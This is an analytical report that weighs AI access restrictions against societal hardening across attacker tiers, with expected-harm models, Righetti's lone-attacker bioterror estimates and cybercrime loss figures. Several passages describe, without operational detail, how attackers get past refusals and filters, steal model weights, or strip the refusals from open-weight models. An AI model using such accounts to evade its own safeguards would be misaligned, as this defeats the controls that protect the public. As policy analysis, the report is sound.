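# Which attackers AI access restrictions stop, and which only societal hardening reaches

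## The attackers and the two kinds of defence

Access restrictions keep a person from using an AI capability. Developers of the most capable AI models train them to decline certain requests, close the accounts of people who misuse them, and sometimes sell a model only to customers they have checked. Societal hardening consists of measures outside the model that make an attack fail or do less damage, regardless of who attacks or what tool they use. For example, a hospital can keep spare copies of its records offline, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it. Both kinds of defence take money and attention, and people who study the misuse of AI disagree about which deserves more. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different attackers in mind.

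Two attackers might target the same hospital. One is a man working alone who wants a ransom. He has a laptop, an account with a commercial chatbot and a few free weeks, and if the developer closes the account, he loses his best tool and must find another. The other is a state intelligence service that wants a foreign minister's medical file. It has salaried specialists and its own computers, and if one developer shuts it out, it can download an openly available model, or train, copy or steal one. Closing an account may therefore stop the extortionist but only inconvenience the intelligence service. Offline copies of its records let the hospital refuse a ransom, but they don't help once someone has secretly read the minister's file.

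### Three tiers of attacker

An attacker tier is a class of attackers grouped by money, skill, staff and time. The low tier holds individuals and small groups, the middle tier organised crime and other well-funded groups, and the high tier state programmes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, covers how to protect a model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it without the developer's safeguards. The report sorts attacks on a numerical scale of five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which line up with the three tiers as follows.

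| Tier | Level | People and time | Budget per operation | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, and better hackers firing at random |
| Low | OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professionals, and strong groups on minor jobs |
| Middle | OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders |
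| High | OC4 | A hundred people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| High | OC5 | A thousand people, years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

The budget grows a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and then a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, within the high tier. A rich criminal group could come close to paying for a routine state operation, but only a state could pay for a top-priority one. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. The budgets probably understate what states can do, since a state that has already built its tools pays little to reuse them.

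The levels rate operations, and one attacker can run operations at several levels. A strong group that spends little effort on an unimportant target is working at OC2, so a state's attack on a hospital may still be low-tier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which uses the scale to estimate losses from AI-assisted hacking, classifies each attacker by the highest level its operations reach, so an OC3 actor is one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

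RAND built its scale for people breaking into organisations, so it fits biology badly. A biological attacker mainly needs laboratory skill and materials. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), written for developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights, avoids this problem by rating each attribute of an attacker separately, most of them on a five-step scale. A trained virologist acting alone would score high on knowledge and low on nearly everything else, so no single tier describes her well. Where biology comes up, "low tier" covers both the novice and the lone expert, and it matters which of them an argument is about.

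The categories also overlap in cyberspace. A private contractor that hacks for a government may have the payroll of a small firm, which points to the middle tier, but work with its client's intelligence and legal protection. A gang whose government declines to prosecute it has legal cover, which RAND lists only from OC4 upwards, but may have none of the other advantages listed there. Google's report on cybercrime as a national security threat describes collaboration between criminals and states, and also North Korean thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges and private wallets. Those thefts use the methods of organised crime but belong to a state programme. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities* (2019), an older scheme, puts nation states and criminal organisations together in a middle class of "emerging actors", on the ground that commercial, criminal and open sources now supply advanced tools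 to anyone.

RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in the same middle tier, OC3, because a robust defence against either takes about the same investment, though the measures overlap only in part. A disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but already has access to the systems the syndicate is trying to reach. The experts RAND interviewed differed widely about what states can do but largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

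### What each access restriction asks of an attacker

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker needs persistence and some skill with wording to get past a refusal. He also has to get past the misuse filter, a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. With account vetting, the developer checks who a customer is before unlocking a capability, so the attacker needs a respectable identity, either his own or somebody else's.

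A developer bans an attacker only after detecting misuse, and the attacker then has to start again with a new account, so the effectiveness of bans depends on how well the developer detects misuse. Under limited release, the developer offers a model only to chosen customers, and an attacker has to be one of them or get in through one. Limited release also gives defenders time before everyone has the capability, a period that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

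Securing the weights demands the most of attackers, who must break into the company or recruit someone inside it. RAND matched a security level to each level of attacker, and its claims are less certain at the higher levels. A company at the third level can likely thwart crime syndicates and insiders. At the fifth level, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system thwarts most top-priority state operations. To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

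Filters, vetting, bans and limited release all depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* borrows a distinction from the analysis of computer intrusions, between infrastructure an attacker owns and infrastructure he uses through an intermediary. The intermediary can withdraw a chatbot account, but a downloaded model belongs to the attacker. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, making it "open-weight", people can run it where the developer's filters and bans don't apply, and small teams can cheaply remove its trained refusals (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*).

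Which restriction matters most depends partly on who gains from the capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, in which the developer argues that the people whom a model would help most towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to steal weights as an OC3 group could. If so, refusals and vetting do more against them than better security for the weights. The argument doesn't cover a stronger attacker who steals the weights and then publishes them. Leaks of that general kind have happened. Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

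### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues use the word "adaptation" for what this report calls societal hardening. They describe harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops a capability, the capability diffuses to users, a user does something dangerous with it, and an initial harm follows, which leads to a wider impact. Access restrictions act on the first two links. Bernardi and colleagues count training a model to refuse as an intervention on development, and staged release or removing a customer as interventions on diffusion. Adaptation reduces the harm further along the chain and leaves the first two links as they are. Road traffic is a precedent. Cars in Britain and elsewhere did not get slower, but *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* recounts that deaths began to fall from around 1970, while the number of vehicles kept growing, because of seatbelts, crumple zones, enforced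 speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving.

Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or riskier to attempt. It can deny the attacker something he needs or threaten him with punishment, a threat that affects states and individuals differently. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Remedy limits the consequences after the initial harm has occurred.

At the hospital, avoidance could mean making staff names and contact details harder to collect, so an impostor has less information to use. It could also mean an international agreement that lets police pursue a hacker across a border. Defence means requiring more than a password to log in, fixing known flaws promptly, and letting only a few employees open the most sensitive files. Remedy includes backup power, which Bernardi and colleagues mention for hospitals specifically, and restoring systems from offline copies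 without paying a ransom.

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for biology, sorted under its own headings of resist, absorb, recover and adapt. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking who places them are avoidance, because they deny an attacker the material. How the other measures are classified depends on what counts as the initial harm, which Bernardi and colleagues leave to the analyst. If the initial harm is an outbreak that spreads beyond the first people infected, early detection, contact tracing and quarantine are defence, and stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics are remedy. If it is the first infection, all of these become remedy, and protection depends much more on avoidance.

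DNA screening is a form of societal hardening, even though it involves checking customers and turning some away. It restricts access to DNA rather than AI, so it works the same whether the attacker used a chatbot, a textbook or his own training. *Small models, big threats* (2026) bases a strategy on physical controls like this, because even where anyone can run a dangerous model, the attacker still needs a laboratory, and officials can work out which raw materials an attack requires and guard them. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) proposes physical supply-chain measures for cases where attackers combine a model with sensitive biological data.

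Most of these measures are older than the AI models in question, so they are easier to specify than to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues drew their examples from precedents that did not involve AI, and found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against attackers who have it. Records of ordinary attacks on hospitals are useful evidence about backups and logins, but less useful for judging how those defences would hold up against an attacker who can try a thousand hospitals at once.

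### Expected harm, factor by factor

To compare a closed account with an offline backup one needs a common measure, and the usual one is expected harm, the probability of an attack's success times its damage, summed over all attackers. Written out by tier, it has four factors:

$$\text{Expected harm per year} = \sum_{\text{tiers}} N \times R \times P \times D$$

*N* is the number of attackers in the tier, *R* the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage a successful attempt causes. Murray and colleagues use these four factors for nine cyber scenarios, from fraudulent emails at OC1 to espionage at OC5.

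Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred attackers each make ten attempts a year, that one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and that each success costs $1 million. That makes ten successes and $10 million in harm. If AI doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the harm rises to $40 million. The extra $30 million is the uplift, meaning the harm attackers do with AI beyond what they could do with the next best means. A perfect access restriction would prevent that $30 million but not the first $10 million, which attackers would cause without AI. Hardening that halved the success rate would save $20 million if the attackers had AI and $5 million if they did not. Hardening therefore has its full value in tiers where restrictions fail and saves less where they work well.

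Hardening measures map fairly neatly onto the factors. Avoidance lowers *N* and *R* because it deters some people and leaves others without the means. Murray and colleagues likewise count an attacker's complete failure to prepare as fewer attempts per year. Defence lowers *P*, and remedy lowers *D*. Access restrictions can lower any of the four, because they take AI away from some attackers and so remove whatever it had added. Murray and colleagues found that none of the four factors dominated the uplift across their scenarios. That is weak evidence, because human experts estimated the uplift for only one scenario and language models stood in for them on the rest. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

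The uplift can also move an attacker from one tier to another. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a small 2025 survey of security experts and forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. When respondents imagined that AI had let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers build elite-quality tools, their median estimate of yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

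The baseline is the harm done without any help from AI. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Roughly $200 billion of this falls on individuals and $200 billion on businesses, and the remaining $100 billion is extra spending on defence. Strictly, the defence spending is a cost of hardening and not part of *D*. The total also omits stolen intellectual property, which is much of what state espionage takes, so it describes the low and middle tiers better than the high one.

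*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes access restrictions in a similar formula, as a multiplier on the harm that AI adds. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to approved customers, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. The general form of the formula lets the multiplier differ between attack pathways, which is necessary because vetting might bring it close to zero for the lone extortionist but leave it near 1 for the intelligence service. All the values are illustrative, and the multipliers have the least evidence behind them of any part of the model.

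When Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological attacks, they found too little evidence to put a number on the result. Cybercrime involves millions of attempts a year, which can be used to estimate *R* and *P*. Biological attacks are attempted rarely and could do enormous damage, so a small error in either factor outweighs everything else in the sum. An argument about them therefore has to rest mainly on which factor a measure changes and for which attackers, since the totals are too unreliable to help much.

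## The case for keeping AI from the many weak attackers

The argument for putting access restrictions first is that they constrain the attackers to whom AI adds the most. The low tier contains many millions of people, a few of whom want to kill on a large scale. Threats of retaliation restrain governments but hardly deter these few. They are held back by a lack of skill, which a capable AI model can supply. A state already employs specialists, so a model adds less to what it can do. If this is right, it matters less that a state can get round the restrictions.

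*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site popular with people who work on catastrophic risks), points out that institutions built to prevent biological attacks have also relied on expertise being rare and slow to acquire. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* cites assessments with the same conclusion.

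### What past attackers wanted, and what stopped them

Non-state attackers have used biological weapons rarely and with little success. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of nine deaths from terrorist biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001.

Supporters of the argument rely most on the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. In the 1990s it tried several times to make biological weapons, including anthrax, and after failing it turned to the nerve agent sarin. It had both the will and the money, spending roughly $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, and poor laboratory work probably explains at least one of the failures. The Rajneeshees, a religious movement in Oregon, succeeded in contaminating salad bars with salmonella in 1984, but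 salmonella rarely kills. Investigators suspect that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which would make that small attack the work of an expert.

These cases only partly support the argument. Aum shows that an attacker can want mass death and fail for lack of skill. But Aum was a rich organisation, so it belongs in the middle tier, and if it could not buy the skill with $60 million, a chatbot may not give that skill to one person either. The attacker who probably had the skill did not attempt an epidemic.

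The rarity of past attempts alone doesn't show how much AI would change the threat. AI could change it a great deal if few people have tried because few were able to, but much less if few wanted to. Almost nobody has had the ability so far, so we can't tell from the record which explanation is right. The record is also incomplete. Righetti notes that police don't always publicise the plots they stop, and that databases miss attempts that people gave up. There have been about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, but some of the experts he spoke to believed the true number of people with such intentions was above ten a year.

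Righetti's interviewees and sources also argued that most terrorists want attention for a cause, and that bombs are an easier way to get it. A contagious disease would kill the attackers' own supporters, and al-Qaeda and Islamic State steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which are not contagious. COVID-19 does not seem to have made either group more interested in contagious diseases. But a lone attacker has fewer people to protect, and some online communities openly discuss using pathogens and accept the collateral deaths. Almost all the experts agreed that the wish to start an epidemic is exceptionally rare, but several still thought an attempt plausible about once in a generation.

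### Attackers whom threats do not reach

Deterrence works on attackers who have something to lose and whom the victim can find. A government that released a contagious disease would endanger its own population and invite a military response. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) judged that states were unlikely to field large biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. It contrasted states with lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups, who have a record of trying. The threat of retaliation does not deter someone who expects to die in the attack or believes the world should end.

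Police are slow to catch lone attackers. One study that Righetti uses found that they averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. He treats the figure with caution because nobody knows how much illegal activity took place in that time.

If threats don't deter an attacker, a government can deny them the means or make their attacks less damaging. The failure of deterrence doesn't show which is better. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025) starts from the same premise, that individuals are gaining destructive power faster than states are gaining defences. It argues for resilience, because a liberal society can't monitor every garage and would lose too much by trying. Refusals by AI models have one advantage here because they apply to every user, so nobody has to identify the attacker beforehand.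 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base their strategy on a similar distinction, deterring states and denying capabilities to terrorists.

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in a dialogue on AI, Kyle Chan argues that the two rival countries share an interest in stopping attackers who threaten them equally. He proposes common rules on what models may help with, so that attackers can't choose the country with the laxest models, along with shared information about people caught misusing them and a hotline for crises. The need for common rules is also a weakness in the case for restrictions, since a restriction in one country does little against someone who can use a model from another.

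### From a laboratory test to a yearly risk

Developers test whether their models help people with dangerous biology, but a test score doesn't say how many more people will die. Righetti's report for GovAI is an attempt to convert the one into the other. It covers a single scenario, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release a virus that goes on to kill more than 10,000. The model multiplies six quantities:

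$$\text{Deaths per year} = \text{people} \times \text{laboratory success} \times \text{operational success} \times \text{willingness} \times \text{take-off} \times \text{deaths per epidemic}$$

Righetti starts by estimating how many people could afford a home laboratory. He takes American figures for degrees, counts the graduating classes still of working age, removes people without enough money, and scales the result to the world. That gives about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

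Laboratory success is the share of each group who could make a known virus as complex as influenza if they had a working laboratory and police did not intervene. Some experts thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could manage with online help. A survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, implied success rates of about 11% for those with doctorates and 1% for the STEM graduates. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%.

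These rates depend heavily on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that each time the required effort doubles, about half of the remaining attackers give up. Of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8% a year. In the survey's median answers, 85% of the STEM graduates' chance of success comes from people who persist for at least six months. To have much effect, an AI model would therefore have to speed novices up a great deal within the three to six months that most of them would be prepared to spend.

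Operational success is the chance that someone who could make the virus would also get the materials, avoid the police and release it. To estimate this, Righetti drew on past plots, including a database with 581 attempts by non-state attackers to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 263 succeeded, but only 10 of the 48 attempts by individuals seeking biological agents did.

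Willingness is the share of capable people who would spend at least a month on an attack in a given year. Righetti looked at past cases and asked which attackers would plausibly have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could. About two STEM graduates in thirty years seemed to fit, or roughly 0.01 per million people a year. He compared this with the rate of attempts to assassinate American presidents, about 0.1 per million. His estimate for STEM graduates falls between these two rates. He sets the rate for people with doctorates ten times higher, since they know the option exists and are more likely to succeed.

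He gives a released virus a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, because it is uncertain whether any known strain could cause one, whether the attacker would pick the right strain, and whether it would spread. Based on natural epidemics, he estimates that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

To model the effect of AI, Righetti supposes that a future system passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the second test, it helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges rates satisfactory. Righetti applies the trial result directly, raising STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. The other changes are his own judgement. He doubles the laboratory success of people with doctorates and raises everyone else's to 1%. He also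 doubles the willingness of the two less expert groups, reasoning that people are readier to try something that might work. He leaves operational success unchanged, assuming that the AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the extra people who get that far.

| | Biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, without → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
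| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing attackers per million capable people, per year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack (product of the rows above) | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

The last row shows why this model supports keeping AI from weak attackers. Without AI, the small group of people with doctorates accounts for about three-quarters of the yearly chance of an attack. With AI, the two less expert groups account for nearly four-fifths of it, though each of their members is still much less likely than a biologist to try or to succeed.

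GovAI summarises the result as a rise in the yearly chance of a lone-attacker epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. These probabilities match the median estimates of eleven reviewers. Righetti's own estimate in the full report is slightly higher, rising from 0.15% to about 1%, or from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year. The number of capable people grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because the newly capable are less inclined to attack. If the AI system could also help identify more dangerous viruses, expected deaths would rise to about 52,000 a year.

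These figures assume no safeguards, so the difference of 12,000 deaths is the most that any restriction on the AI could prevent. Measures that halved operational success, such as better checks on people who order DNA, would prevent about 7,000 deaths a year if attackers had the AI and 1,000 if they did not. An access restriction therefore prevents more deaths than such measures if it is nearly complete, but fewer if it stops less than about six in ten of the people whom AI would have made capable, or if those people can easily find another model. Righetti recommends targeted safeguards, including filters on a model's answers and limited release. He says the size of the risk calls for action but not overreaction.

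### Which inputs decide the result

Laboratory success and willingness matter most, especially in combination. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the STEM graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. The result therefore depends on whether more people want a weapon when it becomes easier to make, which is harder to measure than either quantity alone.

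Righetti's model already accounts for the objection that motivated people are much rarer than capable ones. With 89,000 capable people, he expects only about one attempt a century. But the objection still matters because his estimate of how many people are willing to attack is so uncertain. His range for STEM graduates spans a factor of a hundred, and if the true rate were ten times lower for every group, the estimated 12,000 additional deaths would fall to 1,200.

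Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and arrived at similar medians. This offers only limited reassurance, because Righetti recruited the experts by convenience, though he looked for differing views, and every reviewer had read a draft containing his figures, which may have anchored them. In several cases, individual reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. The median reviewer's range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for deaths.

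*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues more generally against relying on, or legally requiring, assessments that lack theoretical validity or methodological rigour, and calls for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. Righetti's model partly meets this objection because a trial can measure its most important AI input. Developers can therefore replace a guess about laboratory success with data, as a randomised trial of novices published in 2026 began to do. Trials cannot measure willingness, which Righetti expects to remain one of the hardest quantities to estimate, though intelligence agencies may know more about it than the public record shows.

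### Dividing biological risk by attacker

Righetti's model leaves out states and larger groups, so it can't show that weak attackers matter more than strong ones. He chose lone attackers partly because they are the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. This choice is sensible when looking for uplift, but it also means uplift should be large in his scenario.

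In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes a stronger version of this complaint from Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. They argue that AI companies and those around them focus too much on the lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and terrorist groups. In an earlier model by Nelson and Anders Sandberg, the most likely perpetrator of a biological attack is a strong actor.

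A series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, starting with *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, does compare the different kinds of attacker. It covers catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity, a far higher threshold than Righetti's 10,000 deaths. The author's best guess is that about 80% of the risk comes from non-state attackers (range 65–95%), 15% from state weapons programmes (5–25%) and 5% from well-meaning scientists who create something terrible by accident (1–10%), but the author warns readers not to take these figures too literally. The estimates leave out AI systems acting as attackers themselves, which might eventually outweigh the other three.

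The author attributes a small share of the risk to scientists, because making a pathogen much worse than a natural one would probably take deliberate effort. The exception is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which some researchers were working towards with good intentions. States account for a larger share. They have mostly preferred weapons that don't spread, for fear of infecting their own people, though the Soviet Union did work on genetically engineered smallpox, which is highly contagious. The author puts the risk of deliberate use by states on a par with that of deliberate use of nuclear weapons, and attributes more than 80% of the risk from states to accidental or unauthorised release. The author thinks past attacks by non-state groups and individuals were weak mainly because the technology was out of reach, and that many people would be motivated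 to attack if it became widely available.

The estimate of "many" attackers is compatible with Righetti's rates of well under one in a million if AI spreads the ability to make a virus very widely. If all 220 million people in his three groups gained that ability, his baseline rates would produce two or three attempts a year, before subtracting those that police or bad planning would stop. In Righetti's own scenario, the ability spreads far less widely.

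From this breakdown the series derives three priorities: screening orders for synthetic DNA, better safeguards on AI that can help with biology, and more government spending on intelligence and on disrupting plots. It describes these as probably easier to achieve than measures against state programmes, such as a system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The breakdown also implies that publishing a dangerous finding to warn other scientists away from it usually does more harm than good, because the accidents this might prevent are a small part of the risk and the information could help an attacker.

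Only one of the three priorities is an access restriction in the sense used here. The "non-state" category also includes groups like Aum, so not all of the 80% is low-tier risk. The first post in the series puts even more weight on hardening, arguing that cheap physical protection such as masks and air filters could deal with most of the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse from biology. Someone can accept the breakdown and still spend most of the money on defences that don't depend on who the attacker is.

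*Exaggerating the risks*, another series on the Forum, argues that leading effective altruists' estimates of the risk of a biological existential catastrophe by 2100, between 1% and 3.3%, are a bit too high. A lower total risk would not change how it divides between attackers, but it would weaken the case for spending on biological risk rather than on other problems.

### Fraud and ransomware

In cybercrime, the case for restricting weak attackers rests on the very large number of smaller attacks and doesn't depend on a rare catastrophe. According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Fraud made up 85% of that. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that about 453,000 people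 complained of online fraud and lost an average of about $39,000 each, and that Americans over 60 lost about $7.7 billion to all cybercrime.

A fraudster mostly needs time and a convincing manner, and AI can supply both cheaply. The law firm Alston & Bird lists phishing emails, synthetic video and cloned voices among the uses of AI that the FBI documented. A model that writes messages to thousands of victims raises the number of attempts, even if each one is no better. Restrictions can in principle reduce the number of attempts, since many fraudsters presumably depend on commercial services. But requests for fraudulent emails are hard to refuse because they often look like requests for ordinary ones.

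AI-enabled fraud still makes up a small share of the losses reported to the FBI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025, about 4% of all reported losses. That was the first year in which the bureau's annual report had a section on AI. The average loss, around $40,000, is almost the same as for online fraud in general, so there is no sign yet that AI makes each fraud more costly for its victim. The true share is probably higher, because people can report AI only when they notice it, and they often can't tell whether AI wrote a well-written email.

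Reported losses from ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment, are far below the actual losses. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the FBI received more than 3,600 complaints with losses of $32.3 million, and the bureau says many victims leave out downtime, lost business and repairs. The most frequently reported strains most affected sectors such as health care, manufacturing and government. A hospital that can't treat patients for a week may report only the ransom, or nothing.

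These figures count victims and give little information about the attackers. The case for access restrictions is strongest if the losses come from many separate small operators. If a few middle-tier syndicates cause most of the harm, closing accounts will achieve much less. The bureau's recovery team can help in either case. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents in which criminals had tried to steal $1.16 billion, and it froze 58% of the money.

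## The case for hardening society first

Access restrictions stop weak attackers only while they cannot get the same capability elsewhere. People who would put societal hardening first think the time before they can is short. They expect a capability that one company's model has this year to appear in several companies' models next year, and before long in a model that anyone can download. Offline backups and DNA screening keep working after that. On this view, governments should use restrictions to gain time and put most of their effort into hardening.

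Helen Toner makes the case for hardening society first in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and once sat on OpenAI's board. She shares most of her opponents' premises, agreeing that AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that current defences couldn't reliably stop them, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions. She disagrees only with the conclusion that the one remedy is nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control for preventing the spread of a weapon.

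### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is the most advanced AI at any given moment. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A government that wants to know how close companies are to human-level AI has a frontier target, and it can watch the few largest training runs. Denying terrorists help with smallpox is a fixed-capability target, because a model that is good enough to give that help stays good enough even when newer models are far better.

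Training the best model in the world costs more every year, but matching any given level of performance costs less, because chips and training methods improve. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can usually run on a good gaming chip at home a couple of years later.

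These figures describe what a competent company can do, and a lone extortionist couldn't train a model even at a tenth of the price. Falling costs help him indirectly, by increasing the number of organisations able to build a model with the dangerous capability. He needs only one of them to publish its weights.

Rules for the frontier can therefore stay narrow, since few organisations can afford to work there, while rules for a fixed capability have to cover more people each year. Bernardi and colleagues describe the same problem as a choice between relative and absolute thresholds, and expect that rules based on absolute thresholds might one day have to cover individual citizens. Similarly, Toner thinks export controls on chips can't stop somebody from stacking eight graphics processors in a basement, but could realistically limit how many countries or companies build clusters of hundreds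 of thousands.

### Why a permanent ban becomes harsher and works less well

Toner asks her readers to imagine that nuclear engineers kept finding ways to build a bomb with less uranium and less enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a 2025 podcast interview, she describes international inspectors visiting a farmhouse because its few acres contain uranium. Real nuclear nonproliferation works fairly well because bombs need scarce material that few people want for anything else, and only specialised plants can enrich it.

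The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan extend the comparison in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan name three features that make a government intervention extraordinary. It acts on harm that officials expect but nobody has yet demonstrated. It burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

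By this test, Kapoor and Narayanan consider American export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they rank voluntary testing before release low on the scale. Keeping a fixed capability out of everyone's hands would take much more. The government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable models on a developer's servers, which implies a licensing system with continuing authority over what companies may release. The two ask supporters of such measures whether they would also require approval of every new model, or limit researchers' movement between countries. If supporters can't say where they would stop, the two expect the demands to grow with each generation of models, and then with the next dual-use technology after AI.

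They give two American precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. In the second case, the federal government put export controls on encryption software, proposed that the state always have a way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan add a case that went the other way, in which Americans accepted wider FBI surveillance after terrorists took up dynamite.

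In these precedents, officials facing a new technology proposed rules much broader than they needed. The precedents are less useful for judging a tool that might help a novice start an epidemic, since neither bomb recipes nor encryption threatened deaths on that scale. The objection is also stronger against some restrictions than others. The public loses very little liberty when a chatbot declines to discuss smallpox, or when a company waits some months before publishing its model's weights. It would lose a great deal under a law against possessing a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, because the police could enforce that law only by searching private computers.

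Even mild restrictions have another drawback, which Bernardi and colleagues call the use-misuse tradeoff. A developer that removes virology from a model's training, or blocks questions about it, also hinders students and scientists who fight disease. The better society can withstand misuse, the less of this knowledge developers have to withhold. They make the same point about open-weight models, which spread the benefits of AI and let outsiders examine it, but are harder to make safe.

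### The adaptation buffer

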